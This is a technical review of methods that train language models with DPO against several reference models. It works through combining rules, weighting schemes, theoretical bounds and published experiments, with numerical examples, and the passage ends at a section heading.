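If a reference gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 0.05 higher, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 makes that response e^(0.05/0.01) = e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Replacing the reference with a geometric mean of several, π_geo, changes the starting probabilities but not that factor. If π_geo also gives the two responses equal probability, the better one gets 99.3% of their combined probability. Under forward KL it would get 91%, so the choice of divergence matters, but a tiny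 difference in reward removes most of the variety in both cases. Raising β would increase diversity more than adding references that give the two responses equal probability.

### The sample-complexity guarantees

Exact solutions give the best policy for a known reward, but a developer has to estimate the reward from n preference pairs. Aminian and colleagues bound the resulting loss in two ways. The regularised gap is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward on the full objective, reward minus penalty. The reward gap compares the same two policies on average reward alone. Under reverse KL, the bound on the regularised gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the bound on the reward gap in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as much data cuts the first to a tenth and the second to about a third.

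The proofs assume that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, and that the true reward function belongs to a finite set of N candidates. They also assume local coverage, which means that no policy within a certain KL divergence of the combined reference gives any response more than C times its reference probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is

regularised gap ≤ (C/β) × 128 × e^(4R) × R² × log(N/δ) / n

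With R = 1, β = 0.1, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the best possible coverage, C = 1, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 6.9 million pairs, roughly 25 times as many as in the dataset for the smaller Tülu 3 model. Realistic values of C would require even more. Bounds of this kind usually overstate how much data a method needs, so the rate at which the bound shrinks with more data is more informative than the number of pairs.

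The same rate holds with a single reference, so it is not a benefit of using several. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, and also proved that no method can improve on the rate in general. They attribute the improvement over earlier 1/√n results to the KL penalty. They also show that if data is collected in two stages, poor coverage can add a one-off amount to the number of pairs needed, whereas in the multi-reference bound C multiplies that number. The way a developer gathers data may therefore matter more than the number of references.

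For forward KL, Aminian and colleagues obtain a rate of only 1/√n for both gaps, and for the reward gap they need β to shrink in proportion to 1/n. These are upper bounds, so the slower rate doesn't prove that learning with forward KL is slower.

The guarantees assume that both responses in each pair are sampled from the combined reference. Sampling from the arithmetic mean is easy because the developer can pick a reference at random according to the weights and generate the whole response from it. Sampling from π_geo is much harder because F(x) is a sum over every possible response. Multiplying the models' next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step produces a different distribution, because the rescaling factor depends on the tokens already generated. Existing preference datasets come from neither distribution, so the guarantees do not cover the usual practice of scoring them with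 several models.

Extending the results to DPO requires another assumption, that the implicit rewards of the two responses never differ by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 10 and β is 0.1, the policy margin can move up to 100 nats from the reference margin under reverse KL. Under forward KL, if the chosen response stays at its reference probability, the rejected one can lose only 4.6 nats. The 9-nat fall in the worked example would break the assumption.

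### Whether the theory favours more references

The number of references does not appear in the bounds, so it can matter only through the coverage constant C. The paper's result on coverage is weak. For global coverage, which considers all policies, the constant for π_geo is at most the weighted geometric mean of the constants for the separate references. In the three-response example, the separate constants are 10 and 5, so the result guarantees only that the combined constant is at most 7.1, which is worse than the second reference alone. The true constant is 3.9, better than either, because each reference covers a response to which the other gives little probability. Combining references can therefore improve coverage, but the general bound does not establish that it will. For local coverage, which the guarantees use, Aminian and colleagues assume that the constants combine in the same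 way.

Another of their results might seem to count against using several references. They prove that the best value of the multi-reference objective is never higher than the weighted average of the best values with each reference alone. In the example, the best values with the separate references are 0.77 and 1.55, which average 1.16, while the best value of the combined objective is 1.03. So at least one reference alone always does at least as well as the combination by this measure. Similarly, in Wu and Echarghaoui's experiments, DPO with any one of six of the seven references beat every combination they tested.

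The theorem doesn't explain that finding, though. Part of the shortfall is the fixed penalty for disagreement between the references, which lowers the objective without making the policy worse. The same penalty undermines the paper's suggestion to choose the weights that maximise the best achievable value for each prompt. That value is a convex function of the weights, so it always peaks when one reference has all the weight. A developer who followed the suggestion would get ordinary single-reference training, even in the case where two models make different mistakes and the geometric mean raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.78.

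## What each combining rule does to a training pair

The DPO loss uses a reference only through its margin on each pair. To compare combining rules, it is therefore enough to compute the margin that each one feeds into the loss. Write m₁ to m_K for the separate reference margins. The three virtual references then give these margins:

| Rule | Reference margin for a pair |
|---|---|
| Geometric | α₁ m₁ + … + α_K m_K |
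| Harmonic | log[α₁/π₁(rejected) + … + α_K/π_K(rejected)] − log[α₁/π₁(chosen) + … + α_K/π_K(chosen)] |
| Arithmetic | log[α₁ π₁(chosen) + … + α_K π_K(chosen)] − log[α₁ π₁(rejected) + … + α_K π_K(rejected)] |

Multi-DPO computes a separate DPO loss against each reference and adds the losses with weights α. It is missing from the table because it never forms a single margin.

### Three possible responses

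Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and two equally weighted references disagree about which is best. The last three columns show each mean rescaled to sum to one.

| Response | First reference | Second reference | Geometric | Arithmetic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.363 | 0.400 | 0.318 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.274 | 0.200 | 0.364 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.363 | 0.400 | 0.318 |

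Neither reference assigns B a high probability, but neither assigns it a very low one. The harmonic rule makes B the most probable response, and the other two rules make it the least probable.

If A is the chosen response and B the rejected one, the first reference has a margin of +1.25 and the second −0.69. The combined margin is +0.28 under the geometric rule, +0.69 under the arithmetic rule and −0.13 under the harmonic rule, so the choice of rule can change which response the combined reference favours. At β = 0.1, differences of less than 1 nat barely change a pair's weight in training, but whole responses produce much larger differences.

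### Whole responses

In this example, both responses in the pair have 100 tokens. The first reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −104, a margin of +4. The second gives them −140 and −130, a margin of −10. The policy starts as a copy of the first reference, and β is 0.1.

| Rule | Margin, equal weights | Margin, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Pair's weight, equal weights | Pair's weight, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
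|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | −3.0 | +2.6 | 0.332 | 0.465 |
| Harmonic | −10.0 | −10.0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Arithmetic | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Multi-DPO | none | none | 0.349 | 0.470 |

The harmonic rule gives the same margin as the second reference, and the arithmetic rule gives the same margin as the first. Moving most of the weight to the first reference changes neither margin. The weights affect only the geometric rule and Multi-DPO.

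Under both the harmonic and the arithmetic rule, the exponential of the combined margin is a weighted average of the exponentials of the separate margins, so the combined margin lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Each reference's share in that average depends on both its weight α_k and the probability it assigns to one of the responses. Under the harmonic rule, the share is proportional to α_k/π_k(chosen), which favours the reference that assigns the chosen response the lowest probability. Under the arithmetic rule, it is proportional to α_k × π_k(rejected), which favours the reference that assigns the rejected response the highest probability.

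The references differ by 40 nats on this pair's chosen response. With equal weights, the first reference's share under the harmonic rule is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply the ratio of the shares by nine, which offsets only 2.2 of the 40 nats. Even if the second reference had a weight of one in a billion, the harmonic margin would still be −10.0.

The effect grows with length, because a steady gap per token adds up. If the same two references scored 5-token responses at the same average rates, their margins would be +0.2 and −0.5, and the harmonic margin would be −0.39, a compromise between the two. At 20 tokens, the separate margins would be +0.8 and −2.0, and the harmonic margin would be −1.99, almost identical to the second. Over a typical chat answer, the harmonic rule effectively selects one reference, and the developer doesn't control which.

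A model tends to give high probability to text in its own style or that of its training data. With a dataset of responses from many models, the harmonic rule selects whichever reference gives a pair the lowest probability, and the arithmetic rule selects whichever gives it the highest. The switch between references therefore depends largely on style and has little to do with which one is better at telling good responses from bad. If the starting model is selected, the result is ordinary DPO. In the example, this happens under the arithmetic rule, and it would happen under the harmonic rule if the policy started from the second reference.

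In the arithmetic rows, the mixture is the single reference in the ordinary loss, as in Lin and colleagues' DPO runs. If the policy started from the second reference, this pair's loss before training would be about 10¹⁶ under the forward-KL loss that Aminian and colleagues derive.

### Per-token averages

Wu and Echarghaoui apply the harmonic rule to per-token averages, which are log-probabilities divided by response length. They describe the result as approximately the minimum of the references' scores, which is right for whole-response log-probabilities but not for these averages. In the example, the averages for the chosen response are −1.00 and −1.40, which are so close together that their soft minimum is nearly their mean.

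The next table repeats the calculation with per-token averages and multiplies the margins by 100 to make them comparable with those above.

| Rule | Margin, equal weights | Margin, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | −3.0 | +2.6 |
| Harmonic | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Arithmetic | −1.9 | +3.0 |

With length normalisation, all three rules give roughly the same result and depend on the weights, so most of what distinguishes the harmonic rule disappears. A developer who wants to use the harmonic rule with meaningful weights should probably normalise by length.

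Wu and Echarghaoui averaged scores per token but kept β at 0.1, a common value for whole-response scores. *Tulu 3*, which also used per-token averages, set β to 5. At β = 0.1, the example pair has a starting weight of 0.498 or 0.499 under every rule, including Multi-DPO. Even a gap of 1 nat per token between the policy and reference margins would move the weight only from 0.5 to 0.475 or 0.525. With settings like these, the references hardly affect training, whatever rule combines them.

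For a pair's weight to fall to 0.01 at β = 0.1, the policy margin would have to exceed the reference margin by 46 nats per token. Language models ordinarily disagree by far less than that, which is a further reason to doubt that a sensitive soft minimum caused the invalid gradients on UltraFeedback. A fault in the implementation or in numerical precision seems more likely.

### What clipping leaves of the second reference

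Le and colleagues use whole-response scores and rely on clipping to limit the second reference's influence. On the example pair, with ε_max = 0.1, clipping raises the second reference's scores to −105.06 and −109.13. This changes its margin from −10 to +4.07, almost the same as the first reference's +4.

The second reference's original scores now matter only through the width of the permitted ranges, which also depends on the first reference's scores. Varying the second reference while keeping the first fixed shows how much influence that leaves.

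| Second reference's scores | Its margin | Its margin after clipping | Virtual margin without clipping | Virtual margin with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −140 and −130 | −10 | +4.1 | −10.0 | +4.1 |
| −130 and −140 | +10 | +4.5 | +10.0 | +4.5 |
| −70 and −60 | −10 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| −60 and −70 | +10 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +4.0 |

In the first two rows, the second reference's margin changes by 20 nats, but the virtual margin changes by only 0.4. At β = 0.1, the pair's starting weight rises from 0.502 to 0.512. This is effectively ordinary DPO with the starting model as the reference.

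The last two rows describe a second reference that assigns both responses a higher probability than the starting model does, as a stronger model often would. Even without clipping, this reference has essentially no effect under the harmonic rule, because the soft minimum stays close to the starting model's lower values. Clipping also distorts the reference's margins. The version that favours the chosen response ends up with a lower margin (+3.4) than the version that favours the rejected one (+4.0), because clipping allows a wider range for the response with the lower log-probability. This distortion is harmless under the harmonic rule but would matter under the geometric rule.

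With clipping, a second reference keeps a limited influence if it gives only one of the two responses a much lower probability than the starting model does. Giving the other response a higher probability than the starting model does has almost no effect. Suppose the second reference's scores are −80 and −130, a margin of +50. The virtual margin is then +30 without clipping and +9.9 with it, compared with +4 for the starting model alone.

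Clipping also makes the combining rules hard to tell apart. After clipping, the margin on the original pair is +4.04 under the geometric rule, +4.07 under the harmonic and +4.00 under the arithmetic. Le and colleagues clipped the references in their Multi-DPO runs too. On pairs like this one, their MRPO and Multi-DPO runs were both close to ordinary DPO, so any difference between the two must have come from other pairs or from how accuracy was measured.

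### Multi-DPO and the geometric rule

The Multi-DPO loss for a pair is

α₁ × [−log σ(β × (policy margin − m₁))] + … + α_K × [−log σ(β × (policy margin − m_K))]

Wu and Echarghaoui point out that it does not come from a KL-regularised objective. It is nevertheless closely related to the geometric rule, which does. The curve of −log σ(z) bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality a weighted average of its values is at least its value at the weighted average. Averaging β × (policy margin − m_k) over the references gives β × (policy margin − geometric margin), so

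Multi-DPO loss ≥ loss under the geometric rule

for every pair and every policy. The two are equal only if all references with positive weight have the same margin. In the example, at the start of training, the separate losses are 0.693 and 0.220. Their average is 0.457, while the geometric rule's loss is 0.403. Because −log σ(z) never curves more sharply than ¼z²/2, the gap is at most β²/8 times the weighted variance of the reference margins. That limit is 0.061 here, against an actual gap of 0.054.

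Multi-DPO approximates the geometric rule when the references roughly agree, but behaves quite differently when they disagree strongly. Suppose two equally weighted references have margins of +50 and −50, and the policy margin is 0. The geometric margin is 0, and both methods give the pair a weight of 0.5. If training raises the policy margin to 20, the weight falls to 0.119 under the geometric rule but only to 0.477 under Multi-DPO. Multi-DPO's weight stays near 0.5 because the first reference's term is still at almost full strength, while the second's contributes almost nothing.

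If the labels on a repeated pair are noisy and 73% favour the chosen response, training under the geometric rule stops when the policy's margin is 10 nats above the geometric margin, just as ordinary DPO stops 10 nats above its reference margin. Multi-DPO stops when the average of the policy's implied preference probabilities relative to each reference is 73%. For the pair with reference margins of +4 and −10, the stopping points are similar, at 7.0 nats for the geometric rule and 8.1 nats for Multi-DPO. For reference margins of +50 and −50, the geometric rule stops at 10 nats and Multi-DPO at about 48 nats.

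Strong disagreement can therefore make Multi-DPO push the policy almost all the way to the higher reference margin. This may be part of why it failed to converge without clipping in Le and colleagues' experiments.

Wu and Echarghaoui offer another explanation, that the gradients from different references often point in conflicting directions. This cannot happen for a single pair, because the references affect only the pair's weight. Across a batch, different references can give more weight to different pairs and so change the direction of the total update, but a virtual reference can do that too.

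### Whether MRPO corrects wrong pairs faster

Le and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for preferring MRPO to Multi-DPO. Their Proposition 2 covers pairs for which the policy margin is either below all the reference margins or above all of them. If it is below, the implicit reward relative to each reference is higher for the rejected response, and they call the reward estimates wrong. According to the proposition, MRPO then gives the pair at least as much weight as Multi-DPO does. If it is above, MRPO gives the pair at most as much weight. MRPO would thus correct mistakes faster and reduce its updates sooner on pairs the policy has already learned.

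The proposition is false. Take a policy margin of 0, β = 0.1 and two equally weighted references:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | −100 | −110 | +10 |
| Second reference | −108 | −109 | +1 |
| Harmonic virtual reference | −107.31 | −109.62 | +2.31 |

Both reference margins are above the policy margin, so the proposition applies. MRPO gives this pair a weight of σ(0.231) = 0.558. Multi-DPO gives it 0.628, the average of σ(1.0) = 0.731 and σ(0.1) = 0.525, so MRPO corrects the pair more slowly.

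Swapping the chosen and rejected responses gives a counterexample to the other half of the proposition. Both reference margins are then below the policy margin. Under the proposition, MRPO's weight should be no larger than Multi-DPO's, but it is 0.442, compared with 0.372 for Multi-DPO.

The claim also fails with clipping. Setting ε_max = 0.1 raises the second reference's score for the chosen response in the original pair from −108 to −104.87 and leaves its score for the rejected response at −109. The weights become 0.633 for MRPO and 0.666 for Multi-DPO.

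The error is in the appendix, where Le and colleagues start from a correct inequality and change its left side step by step until it becomes MRPO's weight. Multi-DPO's weight stays on the right. For the pair above, the right side is 0.628 throughout, and the left side changes as follows.

| Step in the proof | Left side | Inequality holds |
|---|---|---|
| Apply σ to the average of the separate reward differences | 0.634 | Yes |
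| Move the averages inside the logarithms | 0.709 | Yes |
| Apply "Jensen inequality again" | 0.523 | No |
| Replace 1/α_k with α_k | 0.558 | No |

After the second step, the left side contains a weighted sum over the references of π_k(chosen)/π(chosen). The third step replaces this sum with the reciprocal of a sum of reciprocals, which is always smaller for positive numbers. For 2 and 3, for example, the sum is 5, but the reciprocal of ½ + ⅓ is 1.2. The replacement lowers the left side, so the inequality may no longer hold. Jensen's inequality can't justify the replacement because it goes in the opposite direction. The fourth step raises the left side again, but not always by enough.

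The proof's first line is correct, and its left side is the weight a pair has under the geometric rule. The geometric rule therefore has the property that Le and colleagues wanted for MRPO. It gives a pair at least as much weight as Multi-DPO does when the policy is behind every reference, and at most as much when the policy is ahead of every reference. In this example, its weight is only slightly higher, at 0.634 against 0.628.

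MRPO's weight can also be larger than Multi-DPO's. If the first reference's scores are −100 and −101 and the second's are −108 and −118, the margins are +1 and +10, and MRPO's weight is 0.731, while Multi-DPO's is still 0.628. Unlike in the previous case, the reference with the lower probabilities also has the larger margin. Whether MRPO corrects a mistake faster than Multi-DPO thus depends on which reference assigns the text a lower probability, which need not be related to the mistake.

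### A comparison that would settle the choice

Based on these calculations, the geometric rule is preferable if a developer wants the reference weights to have a predictable effect, but the calculations don't show that it trains a better model. A rule that follows one reference on each pair could still do well if that reference tends to be right, and on a given dataset the model that assigns a response a low probability may be right.

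The existing experiments do not answer the question. Wu and Echarghaoui trained with MRPO and Multi-DPO on the same seven references and found that Multi-DPO did about as well or better. However, they did not test the geometric or arithmetic rule, and their β made the references nearly irrelevant. They also note that Aminian and colleagues tested the geometric rule with only two references. Le and colleagues added a baseline called "Mean Ref" to the published version of their paper without defining it. It could be an average of probabilities (the arithmetic rule) or of log-probabilities (the geometric rule). Its accuracies on the S3 maths dataset are identical to those the preprint gave for Multi-DPO, so even the label may be wrong.

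A useful experiment would train one starting model with all four methods on the same references, and with ordinary DPO as a baseline. It should tune β separately for each method and run each with and without clipping. One set of references should come from a single model family and another from different families, since the rules differ most when the references' probabilities are far apart. Judges should compare the trained models' answers, because accuracy based on implicit rewards would partly reflect the combining rule rather than the policy.

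A developer who has stored the references' log-probabilities can compute every rule's margin for the whole dataset in seconds, without any training. If the rules' margins for the same pair rarely differ by more than a few nats at β = 0.1, the rules will produce almost the same policy, and it is not worth doing a training run to choose between them.

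## How the references should be weighted

A developer who uses the geometric rule has to choose the reference weights α, because the derivations don't determine them. The exact solution of Aminian and colleagues holds for any positive weights that sum to one, and their algorithm takes the weight as an input. The bound behind MRPO also holds for any weights. Choosing the weights that maximise the objective's best achievable value doesn't help, because that puts all the weight on one reference.

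Training the weights together with the policy would be worse. The DPO loss falls when the reference margin falls, so minimising it moves weight towards references that favour the rejected responses. In the earlier example with reference margins of +4 and −10, the loss is 0.693 with all the weight on the first reference and 0.220 with all of it on the second.

Choosing the weights by trial and error is feasible with two references, since trying every split in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs. With seven references, it takes 8,008. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that compute the weights from the references' scores.

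### Equal weights

Le and colleagues suggest weights of 1/K for a developer who knows nothing about the K references. Wu and Echarghaoui call this a reasonable baseline, but object that it ignores differences in quality between the references. They think the references that most improve the policy's performance on the task should get the most weight.

Equal weights also count similar models more than once. Three of the seven references in Wu and Echarghaoui's experiments are Qwen models, so equal weights would give that family 43% of the total weight.

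### Confidence weights

Le and colleagues' own proposal gives more weight to references that separate the two responses sharply. For each training pair, reference k gets

α_k = |m_k| / (|m_1| + … + |m_K|)

where m_k is its margin on that pair. They call the size of the margin the reference's discriminative confidence.

With margins of +4 and −10, the weights are 4/14 and 10/14. The reference that favours the rejected response gets 71% of the weight because it does so strongly. Under the geometric rule, the combined margin moves from −3.0 with equal weights to −6.0, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.332 to 0.269. The policy therefore learns less from a pair on which one reference is confidently wrong. (Under the harmonic rule the margin stays at −10.0, since that rule barely responds to the weights on whole responses.)

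Le and colleagues partly anticipate this. They propose the formula on the assumption that a reference that prefers the wrong response does not do so by too large a margin, but the formula includes no way to check this.

Differences in response length can also distort the weights. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 150. One reference gives every token an average log-probability of −0.8, and another gives every token −1.2. Per token, the two responses are equally likely under each reference, but the margins are −40 and −60, so the reference that predicts the text less well gets 60% of the weight.

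Le and colleagues compared the formula with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on their three small datasets, using a Llama policy and a Mistral model as the second reference. The confidence weights matched or beat the best fixed weight on each dataset, but the differences were minor. Le and colleagues adopted the formula largely because it saves tuning.

This is weak support, because their clipping makes the choice of weights matter too little for the test to show that one set is better than another. On the example pair, clipping turns the margin of −10 into +4.07. Any choice of weights then gives a combined margin between +4.00 and +4.07, so the choice changes the pair's weight in training by less than 0.002.

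The published version of the paper makes the comparison harder to interpret. Multi-DPO used confidence weights in the preprint, but in the published version it used the best fixed weight, tuned on one of the three datasets. Yet its reported accuracies and standard deviations on two of the datasets are identical in both versions. On the third, its accuracies fell, with the Llama policy dropping from 45.6% to 41.1%, or about one standard deviation.

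### Whether confidence weights leak the labels

Wu and Echarghaoui consider confidence weights statistically unsound because the formula for the weights uses the same labelled pair as the loss. They argue that this makes the weights depend on the label, biases the training loss downwards and causes overfitting.

However, the formula doesn't depend on the label. It uses the absolute value of each margin, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes only the sign. Like the reference margins, the weights depend only on the two texts and the frozen references, so a developer could compute them before any judge had seen the pair.

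The loss is not always lower, either. The table shows the loss on the example pair at the start of training under the geometric rule, with the original label and with the label reversed.

| Weights | Original label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.403 | 1.103 |
| Confidence | 0.313 | 1.313 |

Confidence weights lower the loss with one label and raise it with the other. The objection would hold for weights fitted to the training loss or for a formula that used the signed margin.

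A better technical objection is that DPO's derivation requires one reference policy for each prompt, and weights that change from pair to pair may not correspond to any such policy. Combining two references under the geometric rule with confidence weights may cause this problem when there are three responses to the same prompt.

| Pair | First reference's margin | Second reference's margin | Combined margin |
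|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +4 | −10 | −6.0 |
| B over C | +4 | +10 | +8.3 |
| A over C | +8 | 0 | +8.0 |

For any single model, the margin of A over C is the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C. Here that sum is +2.3, but the combined margin is +8.0, so no virtual reference could produce all three rows. This matters only for datasets with several pairs per prompt. If each prompt has one pair, the weights can be treated as specific to that prompt, which the derivation allows.

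So the case against confidence weights rests mainly on the simpler point that a confident reference may be wrong.

### Four alternatives

Wu and Echarghaoui propose four other schemes. All of them use per-token averages, which removes the length problem. Write d_k for the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under reference k. Two of the schemes fix the weights before training, using a validation set of pairs kept out of the training data:

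- Validation confidence makes α_k proportional to the sum of |d_k| over the validation pairs.
- Validation accuracy makes α_k proportional to the number of validation pairs on which d_k is positive, meaning that the reference favours the chosen response.

The other two change the weights during training:

- Previous-batch confidence makes α_k proportional to the sum of |d_k| over the batch of pairs used in the last training step.
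- Thompson sampling gives all the weight to one reference at each step and gradually favours references that seem to help.

An invented example with three references shows how differently confidence and accuracy can distribute the weight.

| Reference | Pairs ranked correctly | Average size of d | Confidence weight | Accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| B | 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
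| C | 52% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Reference C is only slightly more accurate than chance, but it gets 78% of the weight under confidence-based weighting. Accuracy weighting avoids that but barely penalises C, because a reference that guesses at random still gets half its pairs right. Subtracting 50 percentage points from each accuracy before computing the weights would give 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. Wu and Echarghaoui did not try this.

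The previous-batch scheme doesn't adapt to the policy during training, because the references are frozen and their scores don't depend on the policy, although Wu and Echarghaoui justify the scheme by arguing that recent batches reflect the policy's current state. With shuffled data, it estimates the same averages as validation confidence, but from 25 or 50 pairs instead of 1,000. After the scheme failed on UltraFeedback, they also ran a version that gives all the weight to the reference with the highest score on the previous batch.

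Thompson sampling comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of K arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and has to balance trying uncertain arms against returning to those that have paid well. Here the references are the arms. The algorithm keeps two counts for each reference, a_k for successes and b_k for failures, both starting at 5 or at 10. Each training step then goes as follows:

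1. For each reference, draw a random number from the Beta(a_k, b_k) distribution, which has mean a_k/(a_k + b_k) and becomes narrower as the counts grow.
2. Take one DPO step using the reference with the highest draw.
3. Measure the policy's accuracy before and after the step on a random sample of validation pairs. Add 1 to a_k if accuracy rose, and otherwise add 1 to b_k.

References with little history have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and get another try.

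### How the schemes compared

Wu and Echarghaoui trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, which compares answers for helpfulness and safety. They tested the trained policy on 1,000 pairs and measured how often it gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability. They repeated the runs with five random samples of SafeRLHF and three of UltraFeedback.

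Accuracy weighting combined with Multi-DPO did best on both datasets, and Thompson sampling came second. On SafeRLHF, all the new schemes had higher mean accuracy than Le and colleagues' confidence weights. Comparisons with single-reference DPO, and the runs that diverged, need to be considered separately.

The confidence-based schemes did poorly because of one reference, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium. It was the most overconfident of the seven and the most often wrong, and it received most of the weight under both validation confidence and previous-batch confidence. The resulting policies performed about as badly as one trained with only Phi-3 as a reference.

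Phi-3's scores look suspicious, though. To take more than half the weight, its average |d| had to be more than six times the mean for the other six references, which would be odd for a competent model scoring ordinary text. Its harmful effect is also odd, because Wu and Echarghaoui used β = 0.1 with per-token averages, a setting at which references normally make almost no difference. A fault in loading or scoring Phi-3 could explain both observations. Even so, the failure shows that confidence weighting can give a broken reference most of the weight.

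Thompson sampling had a different problem. Validation accuracy didn't change in roughly 30 to 40% of steps or more, probably because one step on 25 or 50 pairs has little effect on a language model. The algorithm counts each of these steps as a failure of the reference it used.

The runs were also far too short. SafeRLHF training had 100 steps, or about 14 for each reference. That is fewer than the 20 imaginary observations in the larger of the two starting counts. If one reference improved accuracy in 40% of steps and another in 35%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 750 steps for each. The success rates probably also drift during training, whereas Thompson sampling assumes that they stay roughly constant, as Wu and Echarghaoui acknowledge.

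### The rank correlations

To see whether the schemes favoured the right references, Wu and Echarghaoui used Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of item pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

They compared each scheme's ranking of the seven references with two other rankings. One ranks the references by their own accuracy on the test pairs. The other ranks them by the accuracy of the policy trained by ordinary DPO with each reference alone. Thompson sampling's ranking comes from its final estimated success rates.

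| Dataset | Scheme | τ with the reference's own accuracy | τ with the policy's accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | Validation accuracy | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| SafeRLHF | Validation confidence | −0.109 | −0.457 |
| SafeRLHF | Thompson sampling, counts from 5 | 0.000 | −0.018 |
| SafeRLHF | Thompson sampling, counts from 10 | −0.098 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Validation accuracy | 0.396 | 0.174 |
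| UltraFeedback | Validation confidence | −0.015 | −0.301 |
| UltraFeedback | Thompson sampling, counts from 5 | −0.047 | −0.142 |
| UltraFeedback | Thompson sampling, counts from 10 | 0.333 | −0.142 |

The last column matters more, because it shows whether a scheme favoured the references that trained the best policies. Validation confidence tended to favour those that trained the worst. On SafeRLHF, this negative correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (the one-sided p-value for a positive correlation is 0.999). Two of the Thompson sampling correlations are positive and nominally significant, but neither appears with the other starting count or on the other dataset.

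Wu and Echarghaoui argue that accuracy weighting succeeds because it gives more weight to more accurate references, which tend to train better policies on SafeRLHF. But that tendency is weak, with an average correlation of 0.254 on SafeRLHF and 0.058 on UltraFeedback. The weights have almost no correlation with the policies' accuracy on SafeRLHF, so the results there don't support the explanation.

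The correlations of 0.481 and 0.396 are less impressive than they look. The scheme's weights are accuracies on one set of 1,000 pairs, and its ranking is compared with accuracies on another 1,000. If the references differed clearly in quality, the two rankings would nearly match. The modest correlations suggest that most of the references were too similar for 1,000 pairs to rank them reliably. Wu and Echarghaoui list this similarity as a limitation and say that larger differences could change their findings.

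They also offer a second, more convincing explanation. Because most of the references had similar accuracies, accuracy weighting came closer to equal weights than any other scheme did. If six references had an accuracy of 60% and the seventh 50%, accuracy weighting would give each of the six a weight of 14.6% and the seventh 12.2%, compared with 14.3% each under equal weights. The main advantage of accuracy weighting may have been that it did not let Phi-3 dominate. Equal weights might have done as well, but Wu and Echarghaoui did not test them.

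### Confidence weights in distillation

Researchers face a similar choice in multi-teacher distillation, in which a student model learns to match the token probabilities of several teachers. Many of their methods also rely on confidence. For each token, *H-OPD* (2026) gives more weight to whichever of two teachers has the lower entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability over fewer tokens. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses entropy to weight the positions in a response, and warns that such weighting "cannot correct a confidently biased teacher". Phi-3 seems to have been a confidently biased reference.

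Some distillation methods limit the damage. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), teachers debate and then report their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each weight is proportional to exp(confidence/100), so no teacher can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. With seven teachers, one that reported 100 while the rest reported 0 would get 31% of the total weight. Le and colleagues' formula has no such limit.

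*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a specialist model differs more, on average, from a shared reference model on prompts in its own field. It measures this difference at each token, puts it on a common scale for all the teachers and uses it to set the weights. A developer could adapt the scaling to DPO by dividing each reference's |d| on a pair by its average |d| over the validation set. In the invented example, reference C would then get a third of the weight on a typical pair instead of 78%, and would get more only on pairs where its |d| was unusually high relative to its own average.

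The method also varies the weights within a response. If one reference is good at mathematics and another at dialogue, a single fixed pair of weights is wrong for at least one kind of prompt. Weights that depend on the prompt would suit such specialists better and would still be compatible with the derivation of the geometric rule. If the dataset had subject labels, a developer could produce these weights with Wu and Echarghaoui's validation schemes by computing the averages separately for each subject.

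### Testing weights on references of known quality

A better experiment would use references that differ clearly in quality, so that we know in advance which should get more weight. One could be a good model and another a copy of it trained on reversed labels. A sound weighting scheme should give the damaged copy very little weight. The baselines should include equal weights and the best fixed weights found by a search.

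The experiment also needs a combining rule under which the weights have an effect. The geometric rule qualifies, and so does Multi-DPO, though β must be well above 0.1 if the scores are per-token averages.

Weights can matter outside the DPO loss, as in Fu and Xue's parameter averaging, where learned weights beat a simple average.

Even under the geometric rule, small adjustments to the weights have little effect. Moving a tenth of the total weight from one reference to another changes the combined margin by a tenth of the difference between their margins. For margins of +4 and −10, that is 1.4 nats, which at β = 0.1 changes the pair's weight in training by at most 0.035. Until someone runs a better test, a sensible default is to check each reference's accuracy and average margin on a validation set, remove any that look broken, and weight the rest equally.

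## Whether several references beat single-reference DPO

Two studies have compared multi-reference training with ordinary DPO and reached opposite conclusions. Le and colleagues found that MRPO beat DPO on all six of their preference datasets. Wu and Echarghaoui found that DPO with almost any single reference beat almost every mixture. Neither result settles the question. Le and colleagues never used the second reference model on its own, so their gains may come from a better reference rather than from having two. In Wu and Echarghaoui's experiments, every mixture included a reference that did badly on its own.

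### MRPO against DPO

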